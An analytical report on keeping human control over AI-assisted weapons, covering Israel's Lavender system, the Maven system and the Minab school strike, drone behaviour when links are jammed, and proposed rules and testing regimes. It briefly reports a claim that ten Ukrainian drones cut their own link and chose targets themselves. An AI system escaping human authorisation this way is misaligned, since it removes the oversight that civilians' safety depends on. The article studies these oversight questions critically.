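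Even a much smaller improvement would explain why armies want the software. A unit needs almost seven drones for each hit at a 15 per cent hit rate, but fewer than two at 75 per cent. In July 2025 Auterion, an American-German manufacturer, announced a Pentagon contract worth about $50 million to supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, or roughly $1,500 each. The Cipher Brief puts the cheapest attack drones at $400. On those figures a hit would cost about $2,700 without the kit and $2,500 with it, a small saving, though cheaper kits exist.

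The saving in pilots' time and exposure to attack is larger. The Cipher Brief reports that one Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a single week to attacks by Rubicon, an elite Russian drone unit. A crew that needs two flights for a hit instead of seven spends less time near the front. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, wants operators to be able to fly drones from anywhere in the country, and eventually wants full autonomy.

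### Drones on a cable

Fibre-optic cable solves the same problem while leaving the pilot in control. The drone unwinds a hair-thin glass fibre as it flies, and the fibre carries the pilot's commands and the camera's video as light. Radio jamming and hills do not block the connection, and the drone gives off no radio signal for the enemy to detect. Russian units used these drones to great effect in the Kursk region from August 2024, and both armies adopted them widely in 2025.

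A fibre-optic drone is guided through a cable, so its pilot can reconsider a strike almost until impact. If a bus pulls up beside the target truck two seconds before the drone hits, the pilot can see it and may still be able to steer away. This makes fibre-optic drones the best practical evidence that an army can defeat jamming without letting software control the last part of the flight.

The cable has drawbacks. Ten kilometres of standard fibre weighs about 0.7 kilograms without the spool, which is much of what a small drone can carry. Most fibre-guided drones in 2025 carried between 10 and 20 kilometres of it, and longer spools left less room for explosives. A ten-kilometre spool cost a few hundred dollars that year, roughly as much as a cheap drone. The cable also makes the drone slower and less agile, and it can snag on branches or break in a sharp turn. Enemy soldiers can sometimes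 follow it back towards the crew.

Each cable-guided drone also needs its own pilot for the whole flight, so these drones do little to ease the shortage of soldiers in an army whose front-line units, according to The Cipher Brief, have 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength. They are also poorly suited to swarms, because the cables of many drones flying close together would tangle.

Weapon operators can break the law even when their communications work. In May 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had repeatedly attacked civilians in and around Kherson, and that these attacks amounted to crimes against humanity. The operators had live video and could have turned the drones away. Because the killing was deliberate, better communications would not have prevented it.

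### Lavender and the 20-second review

Gaza raises a different problem, because Israeli intelligence officers could reach their commanders and did not have to react to an incoming missile. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into an AI system called Lavender. His sources were six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to produce targets during the war. According to Common Dreams' summary of the investigation, Lavender marked people and another system, the Gospel, marked buildings.

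Lavender used surveillance data to score people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In *Israel's lethal AI*, Nover cites a report in The Guardian that Lavender identified 37,000 potential targets. The Guardian had access to the same interviews, so its report is not independent confirmation.

Early in the war, the sources said, the army let officers adopt the system's lists without requiring them to examine the intelligence behind each name. In the excerpt published in Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024), one source said that people often acted as a "rubber stamp" and would spend about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was a man. A later commentary in +972 Magazine attributes the 20-second figure to "intelligence officers", in the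 plural. The original wording is safer to rely on, but it is one person's account of the usual practice and no timed records support it.

The sources put the error rate at about 10 per cent. According to Abraham, the army checked a random sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and approved wide use of the system after finding it 90 per cent accurate. The figure measures how often the software correctly linked people to an armed group. It does not count bystanders killed in strikes on correctly identified men, or test whether the army's definition of membership was too broad.

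If the 10 percent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have been wrongly marked. Checking that a target is male would catch few of these errors. Suppose five of every 100 wrongly marked people were women. The check would catch those five and miss the other 95. The check is weak because of what the officer looks for as well as the time allowed, since an extra minute spent confirming the target's sex would not catch the remaining errors.

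The army also had some choice about how long to spend checking each name. One person spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would finish in about 206 hours. At two minutes each, the work would take 1,233 hours, or about 62 hours for each member of a team of 20. People seldom join or leave an armed group within minutes, so officers could have checked membership in advance.

Abraham's sources described a second system, called Where's Daddy?, that alerted officers when a marked man entered his house. They said that the army sometimes bombed the house hours later without checking that he was still there, and killed a family after the man had left. In those cases the approval was out of date, as it would be for a jammed drone, even though the communications link was working.

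### The army's reply and later investigations

Nover notes that the Israeli military did not deny that Lavender existed. In its official statement, the military called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently. According to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024), the military maintained that the computer's output was only advisory and that people made the key decisions.

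The two sides agree that a person approved the targets but disagree about what that person did before approving them. A written duty to examine each target cannot settle the question, because an officer might meet it in 20 seconds. Timed records of the reviews, including the files each officer opened, would be much better evidence, but the military has not published any.

Later reporting added detail from other witnesses. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that the Israeli army had loosened its rules at the start of the war, letting officers risk up to 20 civilians in many strikes. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it had acted lawfully. The Washington Post reported the same month on disputes inside Israeli intelligence about the quality of AI-produced targets. Human Rights Watch, in an outside analysis published that September, argued that four Israeli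 digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

In February 2025 the Associated Press quoted Tal Mimran, a former reserve legal officer, as saying that up to 20 people had once taken a day or more to review a single airstrike, whereas with AI the military was approving hundreds a week. An unnamed intelligence officer described a file on several people in which the only evidence against them was a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which listed about 1,000 school pupils taking exams. The officer caught the mistake but feared that colleagues might have missed others like it.

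These accounts make it likely that reviews became much shorter and that some were cursory, and the laboratory finding that hurried people check less makes the accounts more believable. But the accounts come largely from people troubled enough by the practice to speak to reporters, and neither they nor the laboratory finding establishes how common 20-second reviews were.

### A thousand targets in a day

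The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The article is a Bloomberg investigation that relies mainly on anonymous officials, some of whom took part in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

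Planners used the Maven Smart System, a product of the American company Palantir. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data for uses ranging from targeting to command. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons for them. The anonymous officials told Bloomberg that preparing target lists had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, and that Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. Press reports collected by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, say that Maven also contained Claude, Anthropic's language model. No inquiry has publicly linked Claude to a mistaken strike.

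The officials said that the order for an overwhelming first attack had shortened the time for finalising targets. As with faster nuclear assessment, shorter preparation did not by itself give people more time to check each target.

### The school in Minab

Two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the southern town of Minab on the first day. The Los Angeles Times reported that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Other reports put the total at 165 or more. The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound.

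Evidence of the change had been available for years. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separated the school from the base by 2017, and a 2018 image shows bright paint, a football pitch and play markings. An American analyst noted changes to the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. That database still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

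The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a New York Times report which found that officials had relied on satellite imagery about seven years old that did not show the school. But an image from 2019 should have shown walls built by 2017, so either the image was older or someone missed what it showed.

A preliminary US military investigation found that officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had generated the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to press reports in Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school*. The site was entered into Maven with its old label, along with other candidates, and appeared on the recommended list for the first day. A reviewer who checked the list against the database would have missed the error, because the database itself was wrong. Only independent information,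 such as a recent photograph, could have revealed it.

### What people expected Maven to do

The officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though it was unclear why. If those staff took the lack of a warning as a sign that the data was sound, they showed automation bias. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that no evidence showed its software was at fault.

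In another account, three anonymous sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but that officials ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Both accounts could be true if different staff used different tools, but the remedies differ. Engineers can add a missing alert, whereas people who override alerts need more time, or commanders who will accept a shorter target list.

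Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag contradictions, and these have already caught some anomalies, a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg. The functions may well help with stale records, but staff could also come to rely on them too much.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's units for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 staff, and Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site. The officials attributed this both to the cuts and to a decision to leave the teams out of planning. If checking a site against recent images took 30 minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. Ten people could do that in 50 hours each, but one person would need more than 12 working weeks.

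More time and attention do not always prevent such errors. In August 2021 an American drone crew watched a car in Kabul for about eight hours before a strike killed ten civilians. The crew and its commanders had mistaken an aid worker for a militant and read his innocent movements as signs of an attack. The Pentagon built up its civilian-harm teams after that strike.

### What the inquiries have found

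No published official inquiry has attributed the Minab strike to an AI error. The anonymous officials described over-reliance on AI as one of several contributing failures, alongside old intelligence, haste and staff cuts. Over-reliance is a human failing that can occur even when software works as designed. According to Military Times, former military officials told Semafor that people were to blame because they had fed Maven outdated data. Particle News' summary, *Pentagon Probes AI Role After US Strike on Iranian School*, reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged using "a variety of advanced AI tools" and insisted that people had approved the strike.

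A UN fact-finding mission reported on 17 September that it had reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out the attack and that it was a war crime, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission said that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site. It judged that this went beyond negligence, because those responsible knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

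The mission's account and the Pentagon leaks only partly agree. A report that a commander was present would be recent intelligence, whereas the database label was years old. Planners might have had both, and the old label might have made the new report easier to believe. The Pentagon's full findings could settle this, but the department had apparently not released them by early December.

Soon after the strike, on 11 March, Chris Van Hollen, Tim Kaine, Elizabeth Warren, Brian Schatz, Chuck Schumer and other senators wrote to Hegseth about the school and other civilian casualties. On 13 July, Democratic senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand called on the administration to disclose the investigation's findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Officials planned to hold the report until after the November elections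 at the earliest, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the inquiry's report within 30 days of its completion. The department could therefore delay the deadline by not declaring the report finished. Officials told Bloomberg that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, while the Pentagon said in October that it was still under way.

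### The missing record of rejections

No public count from any of the three wars shows how often reviewers rejected a recommendation, or how often they were right to do so. The nearest figure comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military. He said in a 2023 interview that an AI system used in Gaza in 2021 produced 100 targets a day, where analysts had once found 50 a year, and that the military attacked half of the system's targets. Reviewers did not necessarily reject the other half, since commanders may have run out of aircraft, postponed a strike or found a better target.

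Ukraine has unusually detailed records of hits because it awards drone units points for strikes they can prove with video. Units spend the points on new equipment. A pilot who breaks off an attack because a bus has appeared earns no points, which leaves a gap in the records. Jamming creates another gap, because a drone that finishes its attack without a link cannot send back video of the last seconds. The crew then needs a second drone overhead to learn what it hit. A cable-guided drone, however, usually transmits until impact.

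As in air defence, refusals leave few traces. If an analyst wrongly rejects a real missile launcher as a target, the launcher may move that night, and nobody may connect it with a later attack. Correct refusals are just as hard to find. The exam list in Gaza became known only because the officer who recognised it later spoke to a reporter.

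## Proposed rules for weapons that lose contact, and how to test them

A weapon that has lost contact can do only what its software and its commander's settings already allow. Proposals for keeping it under human control therefore concern what people decide before launch and what the software does after the link fails. Armed forces have used some of these methods for years, while others exist only in articles and policy papers.

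### Limits set before launch

A commander's limits on target group, area, duration and number of attacks still apply when the radio link fails. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on command in the US Army, treats human control as including the objectives, targets and restrictions that people define beforehand.

The main objection is that the scene changes after the commander sets the limits. Suppose each approved target has a 2 per cent chance per minute of ceasing to be lawful, because civilians arrive or soldiers leave. About 10 per cent of approvals would be out of date after five minutes, and about 45 per cent after half an hour. A shorter time limit reduces the problem but puts many targets out of reach, because a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers only about eight kilometres in five minutes.

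Limiting the number of attacks caps the total harm but doesn't make any single attack more likely to be right. The choice of target group affects that more, because the chance that circumstances change might be close to zero for a warship at sea and well above 2 per cent a minute for a truck on a village road. DARPA's tests at Yuma are evidence that software can follow limits of this kind, but not that the limits will still suit the circumstances.

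### What the weapon does when the link fails

Lost-link behaviour is what a weapon's makers or users have set it to do when it loses contact with its operator. They have four basic choices.

| Behaviour | What the weapon does | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | Carries on with the attack or mission | Nobody can call it off if the scene changes |
| Hold | Circles or waits for the link to return | Its battery runs down and the enemy may shoot it down |
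| Return | Flies back to a chosen place | The target escapes, and an armed drone flies towards friendly troops |
| Self-deactivate | Disarms, lands or destroys itself | The army loses the weapon, and the wreck may still be dangerous |

Designers of other autonomous machines have similar options. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists running at reduced speed, stopping temporarily in a safe state, going back to the start and shutting down permanently. In its worked example, conventional software carries out these actions because engineers already have ways to gain confidence in it. A drone could likewise use a neural network, whose mistakes are hard to predict, to recognise trucks, and conventional software to apply a simple, well-tested rule for turning back.

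A weapon can also combine the behaviours, for example by holding for two minutes, then returning, and deactivating itself if it cannot find its way back. It needs the last step because an enemy who jams the radio often jams satellite navigation too. The stage of the attack also limits the choice, since a drone in the last second of a dive can no longer hold or return.

All four behaviours are in use somewhere. Many consumer drones fly home when they lose the signal, and some landmines deactivate when their batteries run out. In Ukraine, drones with terminal guidance continue their attack without the signal. A Ukrainian defence-industry figure claims that ten drones went beyond this by cutting their own link and choosing targets themselves, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). There is much less public evidence on which behaviour does least harm in a war.

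### Losing permissions quickly and regaining them slowly

A rule for what a weapon does when it loses its link leaves open what should happen when the link returns. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, addressed this problem in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. He starts from a weapon's permission state, the set of actions its software may carry out at a given moment without new human input.

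Suppose a drone has permission to navigate, track vehicles and attack. It loses its communications link, its satellite navigation becomes unreliable, and the software correctly withdraws permission to attack. A few seconds later, one clean position reading arrives. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, that reading could restore permission to attack, although the drone may still be tracking the wrong truck.

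Oktenli proposes that a weapon's permissions shrink at once when the evidence fails and return only after lasting evidence, confirmation from an independent source, new operator input, or some combination of these. Engineers call this asymmetry hysteresis. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21 uses it to avoid switching constantly around a single temperature. Without hysteresis, a weapon could switch repeatedly between being allowed and forbidden to attack.

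When errors are random, requiring several clean checks in a row makes a drone much less likely to restore permission wrongly. Suppose it checks a bad signal once a second, and each check has a one-in-ten chance of looking clean by chance. A rule that needed only one clean check would wrongly restore permission about once every ten seconds. A rule that needed five in a row would do so in fewer than 1 in 100 ten-minute flights. But enemy interference is not random, so this calculation makes the slower rule look safer than it would be in war. A longer waiting period makes the system harder to deceive, but also makes it easier for an enemy to keep the weapon restricted through interference.

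Oktenli would also tie each restored permission to the evidence that justified it. If the target track, the navigation data or the software version changed before the weapon fired, the permission would lapse. He does not want one recovery rule for all weapons, because a gun facing a mass missile attack needs a different rule from a drone circling near civilians. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) proposes similar rules for robots in general. A robot could resume a task only after the fault was gone and someone or something with authority had renewed its permission, and it could make only a limited number of automatic recovery attempts.

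One objection is that an enemy who knows the rule will jam continuously to protect its trucks. Oktenli replies that a weapon should lose only the permissions whose supporting evidence has failed. A drone that may no longer attack could still follow the truck, move to a better position, relay data or go to a chosen area. It might fly out of the jamming and report where the truck was heading, so that another weapon could attack it. He would also keep some types of target eligible for attack when several independent onboard sensors agree.

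This reply reduces the disadvantage caused by jamming but does not remove it. The truck survives for now, and the report may arrive too late. Letting onboard sensors confirm a target also brings back the problem the rule was meant to address. A camera, a heat sensor and a radar might all identify an object as a tank without any of them detecting that its crew is trying to surrender.

In an earlier June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli argued that a mechanism outside the AI should enforce limits on what it may do, so that an enemy who deceives the AI cannot also make it exceed them. Before an action with serious consequences, the system would pause for a fixed time and abort if nobody had authorised it. Under jamming, no authorisation could arrive, so the rule would in effect ban such strikes. A ban may be appropriate near a school, but it would be too dangerous for a ship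 that has to shoot down an incoming missile.

Part of this idea is already established. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes runtime assurance, in which software with fixed rules monitors an autonomous system and can force it into a safe state. Testers use it to try risky behaviour without losing the vehicle. The slow return of permissions has less support. Neither of Oktenli's articles reports a trial, and there seems to be no published test of his rule on a weapon.

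### What five seconds can achieve

A person may be unable to intervene because communications are jammed or because the weapon acts too quickly. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require a decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive weapons that must respond without delay would be exempt. The group wants human approval to become the default, so that the armed forces would have to justify each exception.

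The group writes that people need at least about three seconds to form a basic picture of a situation, and that more time brings little benefit after about seven. It cites no direct source for this range. The nearest are a laboratory study of drivers and a report on equipment for telling friend from foe, and neither task is the same as deciding whether a lorry is carrying hay or soldiers. The group also writes that an operator with ten seconds or less cannot process and override a recommendation, which is hard to reconcile with a minimum of five seconds.

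In the aircraft-identification experiments, West Point cadets had seven or ten seconds to study a steady image and had already given their own answer when they saw the AI's advice. Even in the easier rounds, they still followed wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time. Five seconds might therefore be enough to compare a clear shape with a familiar one, but would rarely be enough to ask for another picture or call someone who knows the area.

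A longer window does not guarantee a proper check. The reviews that one Israeli officer described took 20 seconds, four times as long as the five-second rule requires. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had about a minute, according to the British inquiry, although Americans for Responsible Innovation puts it at less than ten seconds. The group accepts that time is not enough without training, a suitable display and commanders who expect people to question the machine.

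The time available for judgement would also depend on how the law measured the five seconds. If the picture took two seconds to reach the operator and the command took one second to reach the weapon, two seconds would be left for judgement. If four weapons needed approval at the same moment, one operator would have an average of 1.25 seconds for each, even with no transmission delay. The rule would work better if the clock started when the operator could see the target and ran separately for each target.

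A minimum window doesn't help when the link is down, because nobody can answer. A weapon that needed approval would have to stop unless a commander had waived the rule. The group calls loss of communications the strongest practical argument for taking people out of the immediate decision, but also a situation in which mistaken attacks are especially likely. On a front with constant jamming, waivers could become routine, although Congress would at least learn from the notices how often commanders used them.

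The group reports no trial of the five-second rule. Congress has been considering other rules in a defence bill, which the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 10 June 2026. The bill emphasises human judgement but largely endorses the Pentagon's use of autonomous weapons, as Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

Americans for Responsible Innovation also wants manufacturers to show, before they win a contract, where their software works and where it fails. A model card would list the conditions in which the software had been validated, its known failures and the uses for which it is unsuitable. The group gives the example of Maven, whose image-recognition software was trained mainly on data from Afghanistan and was of little use in Ukraine until it received images of that country. Users could have learned of this limit from a model card,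 but a card would help less with new forms of jamming or camouflage against which nobody had tested the software.

### Command in place of control

Hepworth and colleagues define meaningful human control as direct oversight and the ability to intervene, both of which a jammer can remove. They propose an alternative, meaningful human command, in which a commander sets a purpose and limits and leaves the method to the machine.

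The phrase comes from a 2023 paper by Devitt, who used it more narrowly. Devitt modelled the idea on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they would want if they became unable to speak. A commander would specify what a weapon may do in foreseeable situations. For example, the commander might direct that a drone that loses its link continue an attack on a radar station but break off an attack on a truck.

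The two versions differ most when something unexpected happens. Suppose a commander sends drones to stop a column from reaching a bridge, and the column turns round. Under Hepworth and colleagues' version, the machine would have to detect that the order no longer served its purpose. Devitt's version covers only situations that somebody foresaw, but testers could check each one.

Hepworth and colleagues cite an assessment in which mutual trust, the basis of this style of command, does not apply to machines at all. Shared understanding and disciplined initiative apply only in some contexts, according to the assessment, and a machine out of contact would need both to depart sensibly from its original plan.

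Responsibility is another difficulty. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, says Australian commanders must already answer for AI-derived target recommendations that they did not build or review and cannot fully audit. Meaningful human command would extend this responsibility to the AI's actions. Hepworth and colleagues argue that a chain of human decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment, so there is no gap in responsibility. Their argument helps identify who should answer for an attack, but it does not show whether that person knew enough about the weapon to judge what it would do.

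The disagreement is partly about what "control" means. If human control includes restrictions that people set beforehand, as the paper on US Army command assumes, much of meaningful human command already counts as control. The substantive dispute is whether a machine may respond in ways the commander did not foresee. Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their concept with a fictional scenario and offer no field trial as evidence that it works.

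### Forty drones out of contact

A hypothetical example shows why the choice of lost-link behaviour matters. Operators have approved one target for each of 40 drones when a jammer cuts every link. By the time the drones could strike, 30 of the targets are still valid. The other ten are not, because civilians have moved in or the soldiers have left, and nobody can tell the drones which ten these are.

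The drones strike all 40 targets if they continue and none if they return. They might instead carry an onboard check that compares the scene with the one the operator approved and breaks off the attack if too much has changed. Suppose the check stops six of the ten invalid attacks but also three of the 30 valid ones.

Let *v* be the military value of a valid strike and *h* the harm done by an invalid one.

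| Behaviour | Valid targets struck | Invalid targets struck | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 30 | 10 | 30*v* − 10*h* |
| Onboard check | 27 | 4 | 27*v* − 4*h* |
| Return | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Compared with continuing, the check prevents six invalid strikes but also three valid ones, so it is better if *h* is more than half of *v*. Returning prevents the last four invalid strikes but also another 27 valid ones, so it is better than the check only if *h* is more than 6.75 times *v*. Someone who gives an invalid strike ten times the weight of a valid one should therefore bring the drones home, while someone who gives it three times the weight should use the check.

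Engineers cannot measure the ratio of *h* to *v*. A commander whose soldiers are about to lose a town may value each valid strike highly, while a government may decide that no military gain could justify hitting a school bus. The values also differ from target to target. The law of war requires each attack to meet the rules, so a commander cannot offset an unlawful attack with lawful ones elsewhere. People can use the calculation to help compare designs, but not to justify a particular strike.

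The best choice also depends on how quickly the targets change. If 39 of the 40 were still valid, a check with the same error rates would stop an average of about four valid attacks and 0.6 invalid ones. It would be better than continuing only if *h* were more than 6.5 times *v*. A check might therefore be worth having over a town but not against ships at sea.

Suppose engineers made the check stricter, so that it stopped eight of the ten invalid attacks but also 12 of the 30 valid ones, leaving two invalid attacks and 18 valid ones. Compared with the earlier setting, this would stop two more invalid attacks and nine more valid ones, so the change makes sense only if *h* is more than 4.5 times *v*. An engineer who chooses the setting without asking the commander makes that judgement for the commander.

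Averages can also hide the risk of a much worse result. If all 40 drones run the same software, smoke or a new camouflage could defeat the check on every drone, so they might strike all ten invalid targets on one day and none on another.

### A test programme

To make these choices sensibly, commanders need realistic estimates of how often the software and its operators go wrong. The programme below combines the tests that the earlier evidence suggests are most useful. Its pass marks are illustrative.

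| Test | What testers do | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Slip known wrong recommendations into the operator's work | Operators stop at least 90 of 100 |
| Realistic tempo | Repeat the test at the pace and shift length expected in war | The catch rate falls by no more than five percentage points |
| Jammed links | Delay, thin, falsify and cut the link | No attack outside the weapon's permissions in 300 outages |
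| Takeover after an outage | Restore the link shortly before a planned strike | Operators make the right decision in time in at least 90 of 100 cases |

Seeded-error tests need many errors to measure the catch rate precisely. If an operator catches nine errors out of ten, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 per cent to almost 100. If operators catch 90 out of 100, the range narrows to roughly 82 to 95 per cent. Even 300 test outages without a forbidden attack would show only that such attacks probably occur in fewer than 1 per cent of outages of the kinds tested.

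The errors also need to be rare, because frequent mistakes keep people unusually alert. If one recommendation in 100 is wrong, a test with 100 errors needs 10,000 recommendations. At 36 seconds each, that is 100 hours of work, or ten hours for each of ten operators. This is a small amount of testing for a major weapon, but an army that updated its software every week could not repeat the whole test each time.

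Planted errors must look like real ones, or operators will learn to recognise the test. They must also be harmless if someone misses them, so testers should use a simulator or block approvals from reaching a live weapon. Airport security software has long used the same method, inserting images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures of real luggage to see whether screeners notice them.

The takeover test should start timing when the link returns, not when the operator presses a button. Suppose a drone will strike 20 seconds after the link returns, the picture takes two seconds to appear, and an abort command takes another second. The operator has 17 seconds to work out what changed during the outage. Testers should include cases where the right decision is to let the attack proceed, because otherwise an operator who aborted every time would get a perfect score.

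Officials should set the pass marks before they see any test results. Otherwise, people who need the weapon urgently could choose a mark it has already met. Officials should also decide beforehand what happens if the weapon fails the tests. For example, an army might reduce the number of drones per operator or restrict the weapon to targets that rarely change.

### What the American test manual requires

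The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to test military systems that use AI or operate autonomously, and covers part of this programme. Testers must evaluate whether users can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent unintended results. They must also use simulation alongside the live system to explore failures and degraded states. The final evaluation must include data that the developers have not seen, so they cannot design the software to pass.

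The manual doesn't specifically require tests to include seeded errors, link outages or takeovers after an outage. It refers to performance thresholds for AI models but sets none for the people who supervise them. A test team could include all of these under the general requirements, but it could also meet those requirements with a few simulated failures and a questionnaire about whether operators trusted the system.

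The manual also excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until the department has better ways to test them. If press reports are right that the targeting system Maven contained a language model, these procedures would not cover that model.

Oktenli says the manual directs testers to include electronic attack, but the text mentions one kind only as an example. American weapons may still be tested against jamming, because Directive 3000.09 requires tests to include realistic countermeasures, and a companion volume, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.99* (2024), incorporates an older memorandum on electromagnetic effects. The department's 2025 guidebook also recommends testing network failures, slow responses and recovery, and repeating those tests when the software changes. But the guidebook is only advice, and it warns that a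 complex system can fail in too many ways for testers to map them easily.

Oktenli would add a record of the weapon's permission state throughout each simulated attack. Testers usually want to know whether jamming or decoys caused the target-recognition software to make mistakes. His record would also show whether permission to attack ended when it should have and whether it returned too early. A team that already logs the system's data could add this with fairly little extra work, and it would provide a precise measure for the 300-outage test.

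Even a stricter manual would need people to enforce it. In May 2025 the defence secretary ordered staff cuts at the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which issued the manual. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the cuts reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

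By February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 active programmes on one of the Pentagon's fast routes for new weapons, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The office's staff warned that the armed services could use such routes to avoid legally required tests. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) raised the question of whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track programmes.
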